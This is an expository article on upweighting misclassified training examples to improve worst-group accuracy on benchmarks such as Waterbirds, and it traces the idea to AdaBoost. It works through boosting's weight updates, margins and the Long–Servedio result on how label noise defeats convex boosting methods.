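# Upweighting Training Errors for Group Robustness, and Its Roots in Boosting and Hard-Example Mining

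## What it means to upweight a model's errors

Upweighting training errors is a machine learning technique for improving a classifier on the kinds of example it handles worst. Researchers train a model, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train again with more weight on those examples. The usual illustration is Waterbirds, an image task in which a classifier must tell waterbirds, such as gulls, from landbirds. Nearly all the waterbirds in the training pictures have water behind them and nearly all the landbirds have trees, so a neural network can do very well by learning to recognize the scenery instead of the bird. It then tends to classify a gull in front of a forest as a landbird.

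Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the task to study this failure in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, until it classified every training picture correctly. On new pictures, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Just Train Twice* (2021), with settings chosen to help the worst combination. Their network correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land, but only 72.6% of waterbirds on land and 73.3% of landbirds on water.

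### Weights and groups

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that is large when a model gives the correct label low probability and close to zero when it gives it high probability. Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, such as a picture, and $y_i$ is its label. Every example counts once. A weighted loss multiplies each example's term by its own weight, and upweighting an example means making its weight larger than the others'. Copying the example into the data several times has the same effect.

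The scenery in Waterbirds is a spurious attribute, a feature that predicts the label in most of the training data but is not what the task is about. Sagawa and colleagues sort the data into groups, one for each pair of label and attribute value. In a minority group, the spurious attribute points to the wrong label, as the forest behind the gull does, and such groups are usually small. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Researchers report it next to average accuracy because a model can fail almost completely on a small group without lowering the average much.

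### The four datasets

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of the Caltech-UCSD Birds photographs (CUB) and pasting them onto scenes from another collection, Places: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set 95% of the birds of each kind got the matching background. In the test set they split each kind evenly between the two backgrounds, and they weight the groups by their training shares when they report an average. *ExMap* (2024) lists how many of the 4,795 training pictures fall in each group:

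| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 (73.0%) | 184 (3.8%) |
| Waterbird | 56 (1.2%) | 1,057 (22.0%) |

CelebA's training set contains 162,770 photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is blond or not blond, and the spurious attribute is gender. Blond people make up 15% of the training set, and blond men make up 0.85%, or 1,387 photographs. Liu and colleagues also count women who are not blond as a minority group because being female is correlated with having blond hair in these data, though these women far outnumber blond men.

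MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs. A model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions in the data often contain a negation, so the spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The three labels, each with or without a negation, give six groups. The smallest group, in which the second sentence contains a negation but follows from the first, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

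CivilComments consists of comments on online articles, each labeled toxic or non-toxic. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks, has 450,000 comments and records whether each one mentions any of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, White), since classifiers tend to associate such mentions with toxicity. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) explains that the score is the lowest accuracy over sixteen groups, one for each combination of identity and label. These groups overlap, so a comment about Muslim women belongs to two of them.

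### From known groups to observed errors

In Waterbirds, a rule that predicts the label from the background alone gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures right, or 95%, so a network can improve on that rule only by getting some of the other 240 right. If each of those 240 counts nineteen times, landbirds split almost evenly between land and water backgrounds (3,498 to 3,496), as do waterbirds (1,064 to 1,057), and the background carries almost no information about the label.

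Someone who knows the groups can set weights like these directly. Sagawa and colleagues did so by sampling every group equally often, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 63.7% to 88.0%. On MultiNLI the same treatment lowered it a little, from 66.4% to 64.8%. Their preferred method, group DRO (for distributionally robust optimization), does not fix the weights in advance. It minimizes the average loss of the worst group,

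$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The algorithm keeps a share for each group, raises the share of groups with high loss as training goes on, and scales each update of the network by the share of the group that the example comes from. It reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 77.7% on MultiNLI. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved, some fixed set of weights would give the same solution. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and there such weights may not exist at all, so any fixed weighting of a network's training data is a heuristic.

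Both approaches depend on keeping the network from fitting the training data completely. Once a network has fitted every training picture, its loss is close to zero in every group, and multiplying a group's loss by nineteen still leaves it close to zero. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to convergence on CelebA, group DRO and standard training both ended at 41.1% worst-group accuracy. With a strong penalty on large parameters, group DRO reached 86.7% and standard training fell to 37.8%.

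Group DRO also needs a group label for every training example, and that gets expensive. For CivilComments somebody has to go through each comment and note every identity it mentions. Hence the attraction of using a model's own mistakes in place of group labels. Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, describe what a whole family of such methods has in common: a first model comes out of standard training with a bias toward certain groups, and its results then guide the training of a second. In the version of Liu and colleagues, the first model is the identification model, the training examples it misclassifies form the error set $E$, and the second model minimizes

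$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta),$$

where the upweight factor $\lambda$ states how many times more an error counts than any other example. Li and colleagues keep training the first model instead of starting a new one. Most of these methods still use group labels on a small validation set, to choose $\lambda$ and the other settings, so they do not dispense with group knowledge altogether.

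Errors are an imperfect stand-in for groups. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped standard training on Waterbirds after one pass through the data, the network classified 86.2% of the training pictures correctly, but only 7.1% of those in the worst group. The error set would therefore include almost all of that group. It would also include at least 420 pictures from the majority groups, because the network made about 660 mistakes and the two minority groups have only 240 pictures between them.

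### Why an example has high loss

Machine-learning researchers often call an example hard when a given model has high loss on it, whatever the reason. In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) object that the word is ill-defined. They distinguish mislabeled examples, outliers from outside the data distribution, and atypical examples, which are rare but valid. For upweighting, it helps to divide examples slightly differently, because a gull in a forest and a gull at a bizarre camera angle are both rare and valid, yet extra weight affects them differently.

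The gull in the forest belongs to a minority group, waterbirds on land. Its label is correct and the bird may be clearly visible, but the loss is high because the network relied on the background. Upweighting is meant for errors like this one. Giving the picture more weight pushes the network toward features of the bird, which will help it classify other waterbirds on land.

Other pictures have high loss because their labels are wrong (label noise), and upweighting them reinforces the mistake. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) reports that some landbirds in Waterbirds are labeled "waterbird", and attributes the errors to similar species names. A species table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) lists the eastern towhee, the western meadowlark and the western wood pewee as water birds, but the green-tailed towhee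 as a land bird. If the table follows the original labels, the likely explanation is a text search for "tern", one of the seabirds on Sagawa and colleagues' list, which also matches "eastern" and "western". CUB also has errors in about 4% of its species labels, according to *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), but mistaking one gull for another does no harm in a task with two labels.

Other pictures are ambiguous or rare. Some of the Places scenes already had birds in them, so a landbird from CUB can share its picture with a waterbird, and no weight will make the single label fit both. The gull at the bizarre angle is a milder case because its label is correct, but few other pictures resemble it, so the network may do little more than memorize it.

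Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the pictures with several birds by hand. Standard training on the cleaned data reached 80.8% worst-group accuracy, which they compared with the 60% in the original paper. That comparison probably overstates the benefit of cleaning, because Liu and colleagues got 72.6% with standard training on the uncleaned data. Still, the result suggests that some of the apparent reliance on backgrounds was due to bad data.

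The loss alone can't show whether an example is mislabeled or from a rare group. Suppose a network has learned only the background, and a landbird on land is mislabeled as a waterbird. The picture has the same background and label as the 56 genuine waterbirds on land, and therefore the same loss. Symmetric noise flips every label with the same probability. At a rate of 5%, it would turn about 175 landbirds on land into false waterbirds, roughly three for every genuine waterbird on land.

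Experiments on other image data support this. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning* (2021) reports that, on three datasets with 10% uniform label noise, the points with the highest loss were overwhelmingly mislabeled, and training on them worked far worse than training on a random sample. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) varies difficulty and label noise separately and finds that each raises the loss and lowers the model's confidence. Removing high-loss examples to get rid of noise would therefore also remove hard examples that are correctly labeled. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that group-robustness methods have a similar problem, because selecting by loss picks up mislabeled examples along with the minority-group examples it is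 meant to find.

### What counts as descent

Giving more weight to mistakes is an old idea. AdaBoost, a boosting algorithm from the 1990s, did it in each round as it trained and combined simple classifiers. Calling *Just Train Twice* a descendant of AdaBoost could mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

Documented influence is the easiest to establish, because the later paper cites the earlier one and describes what it borrowed. For example, Li and colleagues cite *Just Train Twice* and copy its way of repeating error-set examples in the data.

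Two methods can also share mathematics, whether or not one borrowed from the other. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss. Minimizing it amounts to minimizing a weighted loss in which those examples get equal weight and all the others get zero. Liu and colleagues note that their own method is similar, except that they choose the upweighted examples once, while CVaR training chooses them anew at every step. But a shared formula is weak evidence that two methods are related if the formula is very general. Many training methods can be written as a weighted loss, given some freedom in setting the weights, so the comparison depends on how closely the rules for setting the weights agree.

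Resemblance is an even weaker connection, because two procedures can both concentrate on mistakes while pursuing different goals, without either being derived from the other.

*Just Train Twice* documents no influence from boosting. Its related-work section covers robust optimization and earlier methods that train a pair of models, such as Learning from Failure, in which the first model is deliberately biased. It cites no papers on boosting, or on hard-example mining and self-paced learning, which also select examples by their loss. Boosting may still have influenced the method, since machine-learning researchers may learn it from textbooks years before writing a paper. Without citations, though, the case that the newer methods descend from boosting rests on the mathematics. It also rests on whether they fail under the same conditions as boosting, and the obvious condition to test is wrong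 labels.

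## AdaBoost's reweighting of mistakes

Boosting came out of a question in learning theory. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether an algorithm that produces classifiers only slightly better than random guessing, usually called weak learners, could be used to build a classifier of any desired accuracy. *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) gives the example of a spam filter. The rule "if an email contains 'buy now', it is spam" misses most spam but beats guessing. People can easily think of more rules like it, but a single highly accurate rule is much harder to find.

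Schapire proved in 1989 that weak learners can be combined into a strong one, and Yoav Freund found a more efficient method a year later. Schapire's method needed a large supply of independent training samples, which Drucker, Schapire and Simard had to work around in *Improving Performance in Neural Networks Using a Boosting Algorithm* when they boosted networks that read handwritten digits. Freund's method required the user to know in advance how much better than chance the weak learners would do. Freund and Schapire (1997) removed that requirement in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*. Their algorithm, AdaBoost (short for adaptive boosting), adapts to the errors the weak learners make.

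### The algorithm

In its simplest form AdaBoost handles two labels, +1 and −1. Each of the $m$ training examples starts with weight $1/m$. Every round $t$ then consists of four steps, in the version that Freund and Schapire (1999) give in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*:

1. Train a weak learner $h_t$ on the weighted examples.
2. Add up the weights of the examples that $h_t$ misclassifies. The sum is its weighted error, $\varepsilon_t$.
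3. Give $h_t$ a vote of $\alpha_t=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon_t}{\varepsilon_t}$.
4. Multiply the weight of each misclassified example by $e^{\alpha_t}$ and the weight of every other example by $e^{-\alpha_t}$, then divide all the weights by their sum, $Z_t$, so that they add up to 1 again.

After $T$ rounds, the final classifier takes a weighted vote of all the learners:

$$H(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t h_t(x)\Big)$$

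A learner's vote has a weight of 0 when its error is 50%, 0.42 at 30%, and 1.47 at 5%. The weight grows without limit as the error approaches zero.

### A worked round

Suppose ten training examples each have a weight of 0.10, and the first learner misclassifies three of them. Its weighted error is 0.3 and its vote is $\tfrac12\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx0.42$. Step 4 multiplies the weights of the three misclassified examples by about 1.53, to 0.153 each, and the other seven weights by about 0.65, to 0.065 each. The weights now add up to 0.917, and dividing by that sum gives each misclassified example a weight of 0.167 and each of the others 0.071.

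The three errors now hold half of the total weight, and so do the seven other examples. This happens whatever the error is. Before the update the misclassified examples hold a total weight of $\varepsilon$, and multiplying by $e^{\alpha}=\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$ turns that into $\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$. The rest hold $1-\varepsilon$, and multiplying by $e^{-\alpha}$ gives the same number. As Mohri, in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, notes, AdaBoost therefore assigns equal weight to the correct and the misclassified examples at every round. Relative to the rest, one round multiplies each error by

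$$\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{-\alpha}}=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

which is 7/3 here. The 1997 paper writes the update in another way, leaving the errors alone and multiplying the other weights by $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, but after rescaling the weights are identical.

AdaBoost reweights the training examples so that the learner it has just added has a weighted error of exactly one half. Freund and Schapire point out that this removes the learner's advantage over chance. If the next round produced the same learner, its vote would be zero, so the next learner has to fit a different pattern in the data. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes a gentler update with a parameter $\rho$ that ranges from 0, which leaves the weights unchanged, to 1, which raises the last learner's error to one half.

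The ratio also explains the factor of nineteen that balances the backgrounds in Waterbirds. A classifier that uses only the background has an error of 5% there, which makes $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ about nineteen. AdaBoost's rule gives this factor without group labels because it reweights the examples so that the last learner does no better than chance, which here means that the background no longer predicts the label. A real network's errors do not match the minority groups perfectly, so the rule no longer balances the backgrounds exactly.

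Two more rounds complete the ten-example case. Suppose the second learner gets the three upweighted examples right but misclassifies examples 4 to 6, and the third misclassifies examples 7 to 9. Their weighted errors are 0.21 and 0.14, so their votes are 0.65 and 0.92.

| Examples | Weight in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 (wrong in round 1) | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.106 | 0.061 |
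| 4–6 (wrong in round 2) | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.167 | 0.096 |
| 7–9 (wrong in round 3) | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.045 | 0.167 |
| 10 (never wrong) | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.045 | 0.026 |

Any two of the learners can outvote the third, since even the two smallest votes add up to 1.07, more than the largest vote. At most one learner misclassifies each example, so the combined vote classifies all ten correctly, although each learner alone gets only seven right.

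### Exponential loss

Write $f_t(x)$ for the sum of the votes after round $t$, before taking the sign. The product $y\,f_t(x)$ is positive when the vote is right, and it is larger the further the vote is from a tie. Multiplying out the updates of all the rounds gives a short formula for the weights:

$$D_{t+1}(i)\;\propto\;e^{-y_i f_t(x_i)}$$

The right-hand side is also a loss, called the exponential loss. Schapire explains that AdaBoost chooses each new vote to reduce the sum of this loss over the training examples as much as possible, with the earlier votes held fixed. AdaBoost thus fits the weighted-loss description of upweighting, but it also minimizes an unweighted loss, and each example's weight comes from how steeply that loss rises for that example.

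The exponential loss makes an example's weight grow steeply with repeated mistakes. If every learner has an error of 0.3, an example that ten learners in a row misclassify ends up with $(7/3)^{10}$, or almost 4,800, times the weight of one that they all get right. The logistic loss instead bounds the weight, which Schapire gives as $1/(1+e^{y_i f_t(x_i)})$ before rescaling. This weight is one half when the vote is tied and never exceeds 1, so no example counts more than twice as much as one with a tied vote. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, cite the exponential weights as the usual explanation for AdaBoost's poor results on mislabeled data.

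The loss also leads to AdaBoost's main guarantee. An example that the vote gets wrong has an exponential loss of at least 1, so the fraction of training errors cannot be larger than the average loss. That average equals the product of the sums $Z_t$, which gives

$$\text{training error}\;\le\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}2\sqrt{\varepsilon_t(1-\varepsilon_t)}\;\le\;\exp\Big(-2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t^2\Big),\qquad \gamma_t=\tfrac12-\varepsilon_t.$$

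For the three rounds above, the product is 0.52, so the bound allows up to five mistakes, though the vote makes none. The bound is more useful over many rounds. If every learner has an error of 0.3, it falls below one tenth after 27 rounds, which guarantees no mistakes on ten examples. Learners with an error of 49% would need about 35,000 rounds to guarantee a perfect fit to a thousand examples. These guarantees require each learner to beat chance by some fixed amount on the weighted examples it receives. This gets harder as training goes on, and learners that are too weak can fail to do it.

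AdaBoost's success on new data depends on its search for the learner that does best on the current weights, as well as on minimizing the exponential loss. *Explaining AdaBoost* (Schapire, 2013) describes an experiment with 1,000 training examples, each a string of 10,000 random values of +1 or −1, labeled by the majority of three particular values. Each weak learner read one value. AdaBoost made no mistakes on new examples from the third round on. Ordinary gradient descent reduced the same loss much faster, yet its test error never fell much below 40%. A version of AdaBoost that picked its learners at random also reached a low loss eventually, but did just as badly on the test.

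### Margins

Dividing $y\,f(x)$ by the sum of the votes gives the margin of an example, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how confidently the vote is right. In the ten-example case, examples 1 to 3 have a margin of 0.58, examples 4 to 6 have 0.35, and examples 7 to 9 have 0.08. Example 10, on which the learners agree, has a margin of 1. In the final column of the table, examples with smaller margins have larger weights. AdaBoost can therefore keep reweighting after the vote has stopped making mistakes.

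It is often worth continuing to run AdaBoost after its training error reaches zero. Winston and Ortiz, in notes for an MIT course, tell students to stop once the vote classifies every sample correctly, which is sensible in a hand calculation. On a character-recognition dataset that Schapire discusses, AdaBoost with decision trees reached zero training error after five rounds, with a test error of 8.4%. After 1,000 rounds, the test error was 3.1%. The training error stayed at zero between those rounds, but the margins grew. After five rounds, 7.7% of the training examples had margins below 0.5, and after 100 rounds none did.

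Theory offers some support. The error on new data is, with high probability, at most

$$\Pr[\text{training margin}\le\theta]+\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{m\,\theta^2}}\right)$$

for any $\theta>0$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the weak learners and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The number of rounds does not appear. The bound is too loose to predict actual error rates, though, and Leo Breiman built a classifier whose margins were uniformly better than another's but whose test accuracy was worse. Margins explain why many rounds need not cause overfitting. They don't justify making the margins as large as possible at any cost.

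### A game against an adversary

Boosting can also be seen as a game between a learner and an adversary. The adversary weights the training examples to make the learner's task difficult, and the learner picks a classifier that does well under those weights. In AdaBoost, the reweighting step serves as the adversary.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem for such games connects weak learning to margins. If for every weighting some classifier has an error of at most $\tfrac12-\gamma$, then some fixed weighted vote has a margin of at least $2\gamma$ on every training example. Suppose that, for the ten examples, the learner can choose only among the three classifiers above. The adversary's best choice is to put a weight of 1/9 on each of the first nine examples and none on the tenth. Every classifier then has an error of one third, so $\gamma$ is 1/6. Giving the classifiers equal votes produces a margin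 of exactly 1/3, or $2\gamma$, on those nine examples. AdaBoost's smallest margin after three rounds is only 0.08, but a fourth round, in which the first classifier again has the lowest error, raises it to 0.15. Other boosting methods, including LPBoost, maximize the smallest margin directly, as Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025) note in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*.

Freund and Schapire derived AdaBoost from an algorithm for a similar problem, which they illustrate with a gambler who divides his money among friends and gives more to those who have been winning. Training examples take the place of the friends, and an example gains weight when a learner gets it wrong. Group DRO also raises weights in response to losses, but it can only move weight between whole groups, while AdaBoost can concentrate weight on a single picture, whether that is a waterbird on land or a mislabeled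 landbird.

### Which features matter for comparison

Concentrating on mistakes is only one part of AdaBoost. Methods that share it can differ in several other ways:

- AdaBoost recomputes the weights in every round, using the newest learner's errors.
- The changes compound from round to round, and no cap limits the weight of an example.
- Every learner keeps its vote in the final classifier.
- The learners are weak, so each round leaves errors for the next one to work on.
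- The goal is average accuracy.

*SelfieBoost* (2014) explains that training on one classifier's mistakes can make the next one worse on the examples the first handled well. AdaBoost deals with this by keeping every learner and combining their votes. SelfieBoost keeps only its last network, so it needs a penalty that holds each network's predictions close to those of the one before. In the ten-example case, discarding the first two learners would reduce the number of correct predictions from ten to seven.

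AdaBoost's final vote can retain a learner that relies on a misleading cue. On Waterbirds, a background-only learner would enter the vote with a weight of 1.47 and vote against every waterbird on land, so later learners would have to outvote it. Giving it that weight makes sense if the goal is average accuracy, because the background usually matches the type of bird. Freund and Schapire state the goal as low error on a given distribution over the training examples, which is ordinarily uniform. AdaBoost changes the example weights to reach that goal, and the final classifier may still do badly on a small group.

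Boosting has nevertheless been useful for small groups in at least one early case. In *Training Methods for Adaptive Boosting of Neural Networks*, Schwenk and Bengio used handwritten digits from 203 writers. Their data contained 100 zeros drawn counterclockwise and only three clockwise. They argued that clustering methods would probably ignore such a rare style because it contributes so little to the total error. In earlier work they had labeled the styles by hand, which is not feasible for a large training set. AdaBoost's emphasis on errors replaced those labels, much as an error set replaces group labels in *Just Train Twice*. But they wanted to cover the rare styles to lower the overall error, which they reported as about 1.4%, and they had no misleading cue to remove.

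### When the learner makes no mistakes

Schwenk and Bengio's success shows that neural networks can serve as AdaBoost's learners, but a network that fits its training set perfectly cannot. Its weighted error $\varepsilon$ is zero, so the formula for its vote divides by zero and the vote is infinite. The 1997 form of the update multiplies the weight of each correctly classified example by $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is also zero. Since the network classifies every example correctly, every weight becomes zero, leaving no distribution on which to train a second learner.

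This is normal for modern networks. *A Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotic Theory for Boosting and Minimum-$\ell_1$-Norm Interpolated Classifiers* (2020) lists neural networks and ensembles among the methods that often reach zero training error, even when the labels are random. Zero training error causes no difficulty for ensembles. *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (2015) even recommends running AdaBoost for many rounds with deep trees, and shows that the result is a sum of classifiers that each fit the training data perfectly. AdaBoost needs the learner in each round to make some errors on its weighted data, but the combined vote may fit every training example.

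Two-stage methods have the same requirement. If the identification model classifies every training example correctly, the error set is empty and the second stage is just standard training again. Stopping the identification model early is one way to keep it from fitting the data completely. The network that Sagawa and colleagues stopped after one pass through Waterbirds had an error of 13.8%, so AdaBoost's rule would weight each misclassified image about six times as heavily as each correctly classified one. *Just Train Twice* tunes this factor instead of computing it from the error.

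## How label noise defeats boosting

AdaBoost gives an example more weight each time a learner gets it wrong, and a learner that has found the true pattern gets every mislabeled example wrong. In *Experiments with a New Boosting Algorithm* (1996), Freund and Schapire boosted a classifier of handwritten digits and found that some of the images with the largest weights were very atypical or had the wrong label. In later rounds, most of the highest-weight images were near-identical digits with different labels.

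The same paper compares AdaBoost with bagging, a method by Leo Breiman that trains each classifier on a random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, and gives every classifier an equal vote. On 27 benchmark problems with their original labels, AdaBoost reduced the error of the decision-tree algorithm C4.5 by 24.8% on average, and bagging reduced it by 20.0%. Unlike AdaBoost, bagging doesn't reweight examples based on earlier classifiers' mistakes, so if noise hurts AdaBoost but not bagging, the reweighting is the likely cause.

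### Experiments with flipped labels

Dietterich (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, ran that comparison on nine datasets. He picked 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples at random and gave each a wrong label. Then he trained a single C4.5 tree, 200 bagged trees and up to 100 boosted trees, and counted the datasets on which one method was significantly better than another:

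| Noise | AdaBoost against one tree | Bagging against one tree | AdaBoost against bagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 wins, 0 losses | 4 wins, 0 losses | 5 wins, 0 losses |
| 5% | 3 wins, 3 losses | 6 wins, 0 losses | 1 win, 5 losses |
| 10% | 2 wins, 3 losses | 5 wins, 0 losses | 1 win, 6 losses |
| 20% | 3 wins, 6 losses | 7 wins, 0 losses | 0 wins, 6 losses |

The remaining datasets are ties. At 20% noise, boosting a tree was more likely to make it worse than to improve it. The counts are somewhat rough, because Dietterich's significance test produces too many false positives. He also chose these nine datasets because the ensemble methods had differed on them, usually in AdaBoost's favor, so some of AdaBoost's drop between 0% and 5% noise may be regression to the mean. That does not explain why AdaBoost had six losses and no wins against bagging at 20%.

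Experiments with neural networks gave a similar result. In *Popular Ensemble Methods*, Opitz and Maclin (2011, first published in 1999) added 5% to 30% noise to four datasets and trained ensembles of networks on them. As the noise increased, bagging's advantage over a single network generally grew, while AdaBoost's gains were much smaller and sometimes shrank. The noise corrupted the input features as well as the labels, so this is weaker evidence about label noise alone.

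Unlike bagging, AdaBoost upweights the examples it misclassifies and gives more accurate learners a larger vote. Tuning those votes can itself cause overfitting. Opitz and Maclin also tested Arcing, a method of Breiman's that upweights mistakes but counts all votes equally. Noise reduced its gains too, though less than AdaBoost's. Unequal votes may add to the damage, but they can't be the whole cause.

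### Where the weight goes

The usual explanation is that boosting concentrates weight on examples that no sensible learner can fit. Dietterich checked this on a medical dataset called sick, in which he had corrupted 560 of the 2,800 training labels (20%). The corrupted examples soon held half of the total weight, so each one counted, on average, four times as much as a correctly labeled example.

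After each round, AdaBoost reweights the training examples so that the last learner's errors carry half of the total weight. If the first tree predicts every true label, its errors are exactly the mislabeled examples, which then carry half of the weight. To do better than chance on the new weights, the second tree has to fit at least some of those wrong labels.

Dietterich's boosted trees behaved roughly like this. Their individual error rates on the noisy version of the sick dataset were close to 45%, not far from guessing. He had corrupted the test labels too, so even a perfect tree would have had an error rate of 20%. He suggests that noise may even help bagging. Each random sample leaves out 36.8% of the training examples on average, so each mislabeled example is missing from more than a third of the trees, and the trees differ more from one another. He did not test that part of the explanation.

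Limiting the weights on misclassified examples helps against label noise. LogitBoost limits them by replacing the exponential loss with the logistic loss. MadaBoost goes further and gives every misclassified example the same weight, much as *Just Train Twice* does with its error set, but it recomputes the weights each round. In *A more robust boosting algorithm*, Freund (2009) trained AdaBoost and LogitBoost on artificial data with 10% of the labels flipped. Measured against the true labels, AdaBoost's error was 11.5% and LogitBoost's was 7.1%.

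### The theorem

Long and Servedio asked whether AdaBoost's difficulty with noise comes only from its exponential weights, and proved that it does not. Their theorem covers every boosting method that works by minimizing a convex potential. This is a loss $\varphi(z)$, where $z=y\,f(x)$ is positive when the vote is right, that meets these conditions:

- It is convex and never increases, and its slope changes continuously.
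- Its slope at $z=0$ is negative.
- It approaches zero as $z$ grows.

The exponential loss $e^{-z}$, the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, and MadaBoost's loss, which is $1-z$ for wrong votes and $e^{-z}$ for right ones, are all convex. Since the steepness of the loss sets an example's weight, convexity means that the weight never falls as the vote on the example becomes more wrong.

According to the theorem, for any convex potential and any rate of symmetric label noise between 0 and 50%, there is a dataset that a vote over the base classifiers can classify perfectly, but on which the vote that minimizes the potential under noise gets half of the examples wrong. Four examples are enough, two of them identical.

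The construction uses two base classifiers, which simply report the two coordinates of a point, $h_1(x)=x_1$ and $h_2(x)=x_2$. The combined vote is $\alpha_1x_1+\alpha_2x_2$. All four examples have the label +1:

| Example | Copies | Point | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin | 1 | $(1,\,0)$ | $\alpha_1$ |
| Penalizer | 2 | $(\gamma,\,-\gamma)$ | $\gamma(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)$ |
| Puller | 1 | $(\gamma,\,5\gamma)$ | $\gamma(\alpha_1+5\alpha_2)$ |

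Here $\gamma$ is a positive number less than 1/6. The vote is correct on every example if $\alpha_2$ is zero and $\alpha_1$ is positive. Without noise, the loss then approaches zero as $\alpha_1$ grows.

Now flip each label with probability $\eta$. An example with vote $v$ has an expected loss of

$$(1-\eta)\,\varphi(v)+\eta\,\varphi(-v).$$

As the vote becomes more confident, the first term falls and the second, which comes from the flipped copies, rises. For the exponential loss at 10% noise, the two balance at a vote of $\tfrac12\ln 9$, or about 1.10.

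Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.05. With $\alpha_2=0$, a vote of 1.10 for the penalizers requires an $\alpha_1$ of about 22. But the large-margin example's vote is $\alpha_1$, so its flipped copy would then have a loss of $e^{22}$, more than three billion. The flipped copy therefore limits $\alpha_1$ to about 1.3, which gives the penalizers and the puller votes of about 0.06, barely above zero.

The loss on those three examples can still come down if $\alpha_2$ changes. Raising $\alpha_2$ by 1 adds 0.25 to the puller's vote and takes 0.05 from each penalizer. Near a tie the loss is about equally steep for all of them, so a gain of 0.25 is worth more than two losses of 0.05. The minimum lies at about $\alpha_1=1.27$ and $\alpha_2=2.01$:

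| | Best vote with $\alpha_2=0$ | Vote with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Large margin | 1.28 | 1.27 |
| Penalizer (two copies) | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Puller | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Average loss under noise | 0.866 | 0.839 |
| Correct on clean labels | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The logistic loss has its minimum at about $\alpha_1=2.92$ and $\alpha_2=3.54$, and the resulting classifier also misclassifies both penalizers. This loss penalizes a confident vote on the flipped copy far less, but still enough to keep $\alpha_1$ from growing.

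The harmful noise here is on the large-margin example, which is the easiest in the set. If that example alone were free of noise, $\alpha_1$ could rise to 22 and the vote would classify every example correctly, even with a tenth of the penalizers' labels flipped. The examples that the vote misclassifies have mostly correct labels, and the correct rule classifies them with only a small margin. Wrong labels on easy examples can therefore cause errors on hard examples whose labels are right, which is a bad property in a method meant to help with hard examples.

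For the general case, Long and Servedio show that some $\gamma$ always puts the minimum at $\alpha_2=(1+\gamma)\alpha_1$, which gives the penalizers a vote of $-\gamma^2\alpha_1$. Because they choose $\gamma$ to fit the loss and the noise rate, the theorem shows that this failure can occur, but not how often real data have this shape. It also leaves open whether a convex method could tolerate noise below some rate that depends on $\gamma$.

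### Early stopping and limits on the votes

Long and Servedio prove that neither of two standard precautions against overfitting, stopping training early and limiting the total weight of the votes, protects these methods from label noise.

Stopping early, even after one round, does not help if the four points are rotated around the origin until the minimum of the loss lies along one of the two coordinate axes. The loss also falls most steeply in that direction at the start, so the first round picks the base classifier for that axis and goes straight to the bad minimum.

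Showing that boosting fails when the votes are limited takes a different dataset, with one positive example at $(2\gamma,-\gamma)$ and another, weighted slightly less, at $(-\gamma,2\gamma)$. Equal positive votes would classify both correctly. But if the limit is $|\alpha_1|+|\alpha_2|\le C$ and $\gamma$ is tiny, every possible combined vote is close to zero, where the loss is almost a straight line. Making a correct vote more confident then lowers the loss about as much as moving a wrong vote toward the correct label by the same amount. Minimizing the loss therefore puts all of $C$ on $\alpha_1$, which favors the slightly heavier example and misclassifies the other. The proof assumes that the user fixes $C$ before seeing the data. Long and Servedio suspect, but have not proved, that adapting $C$ to the data would not help.

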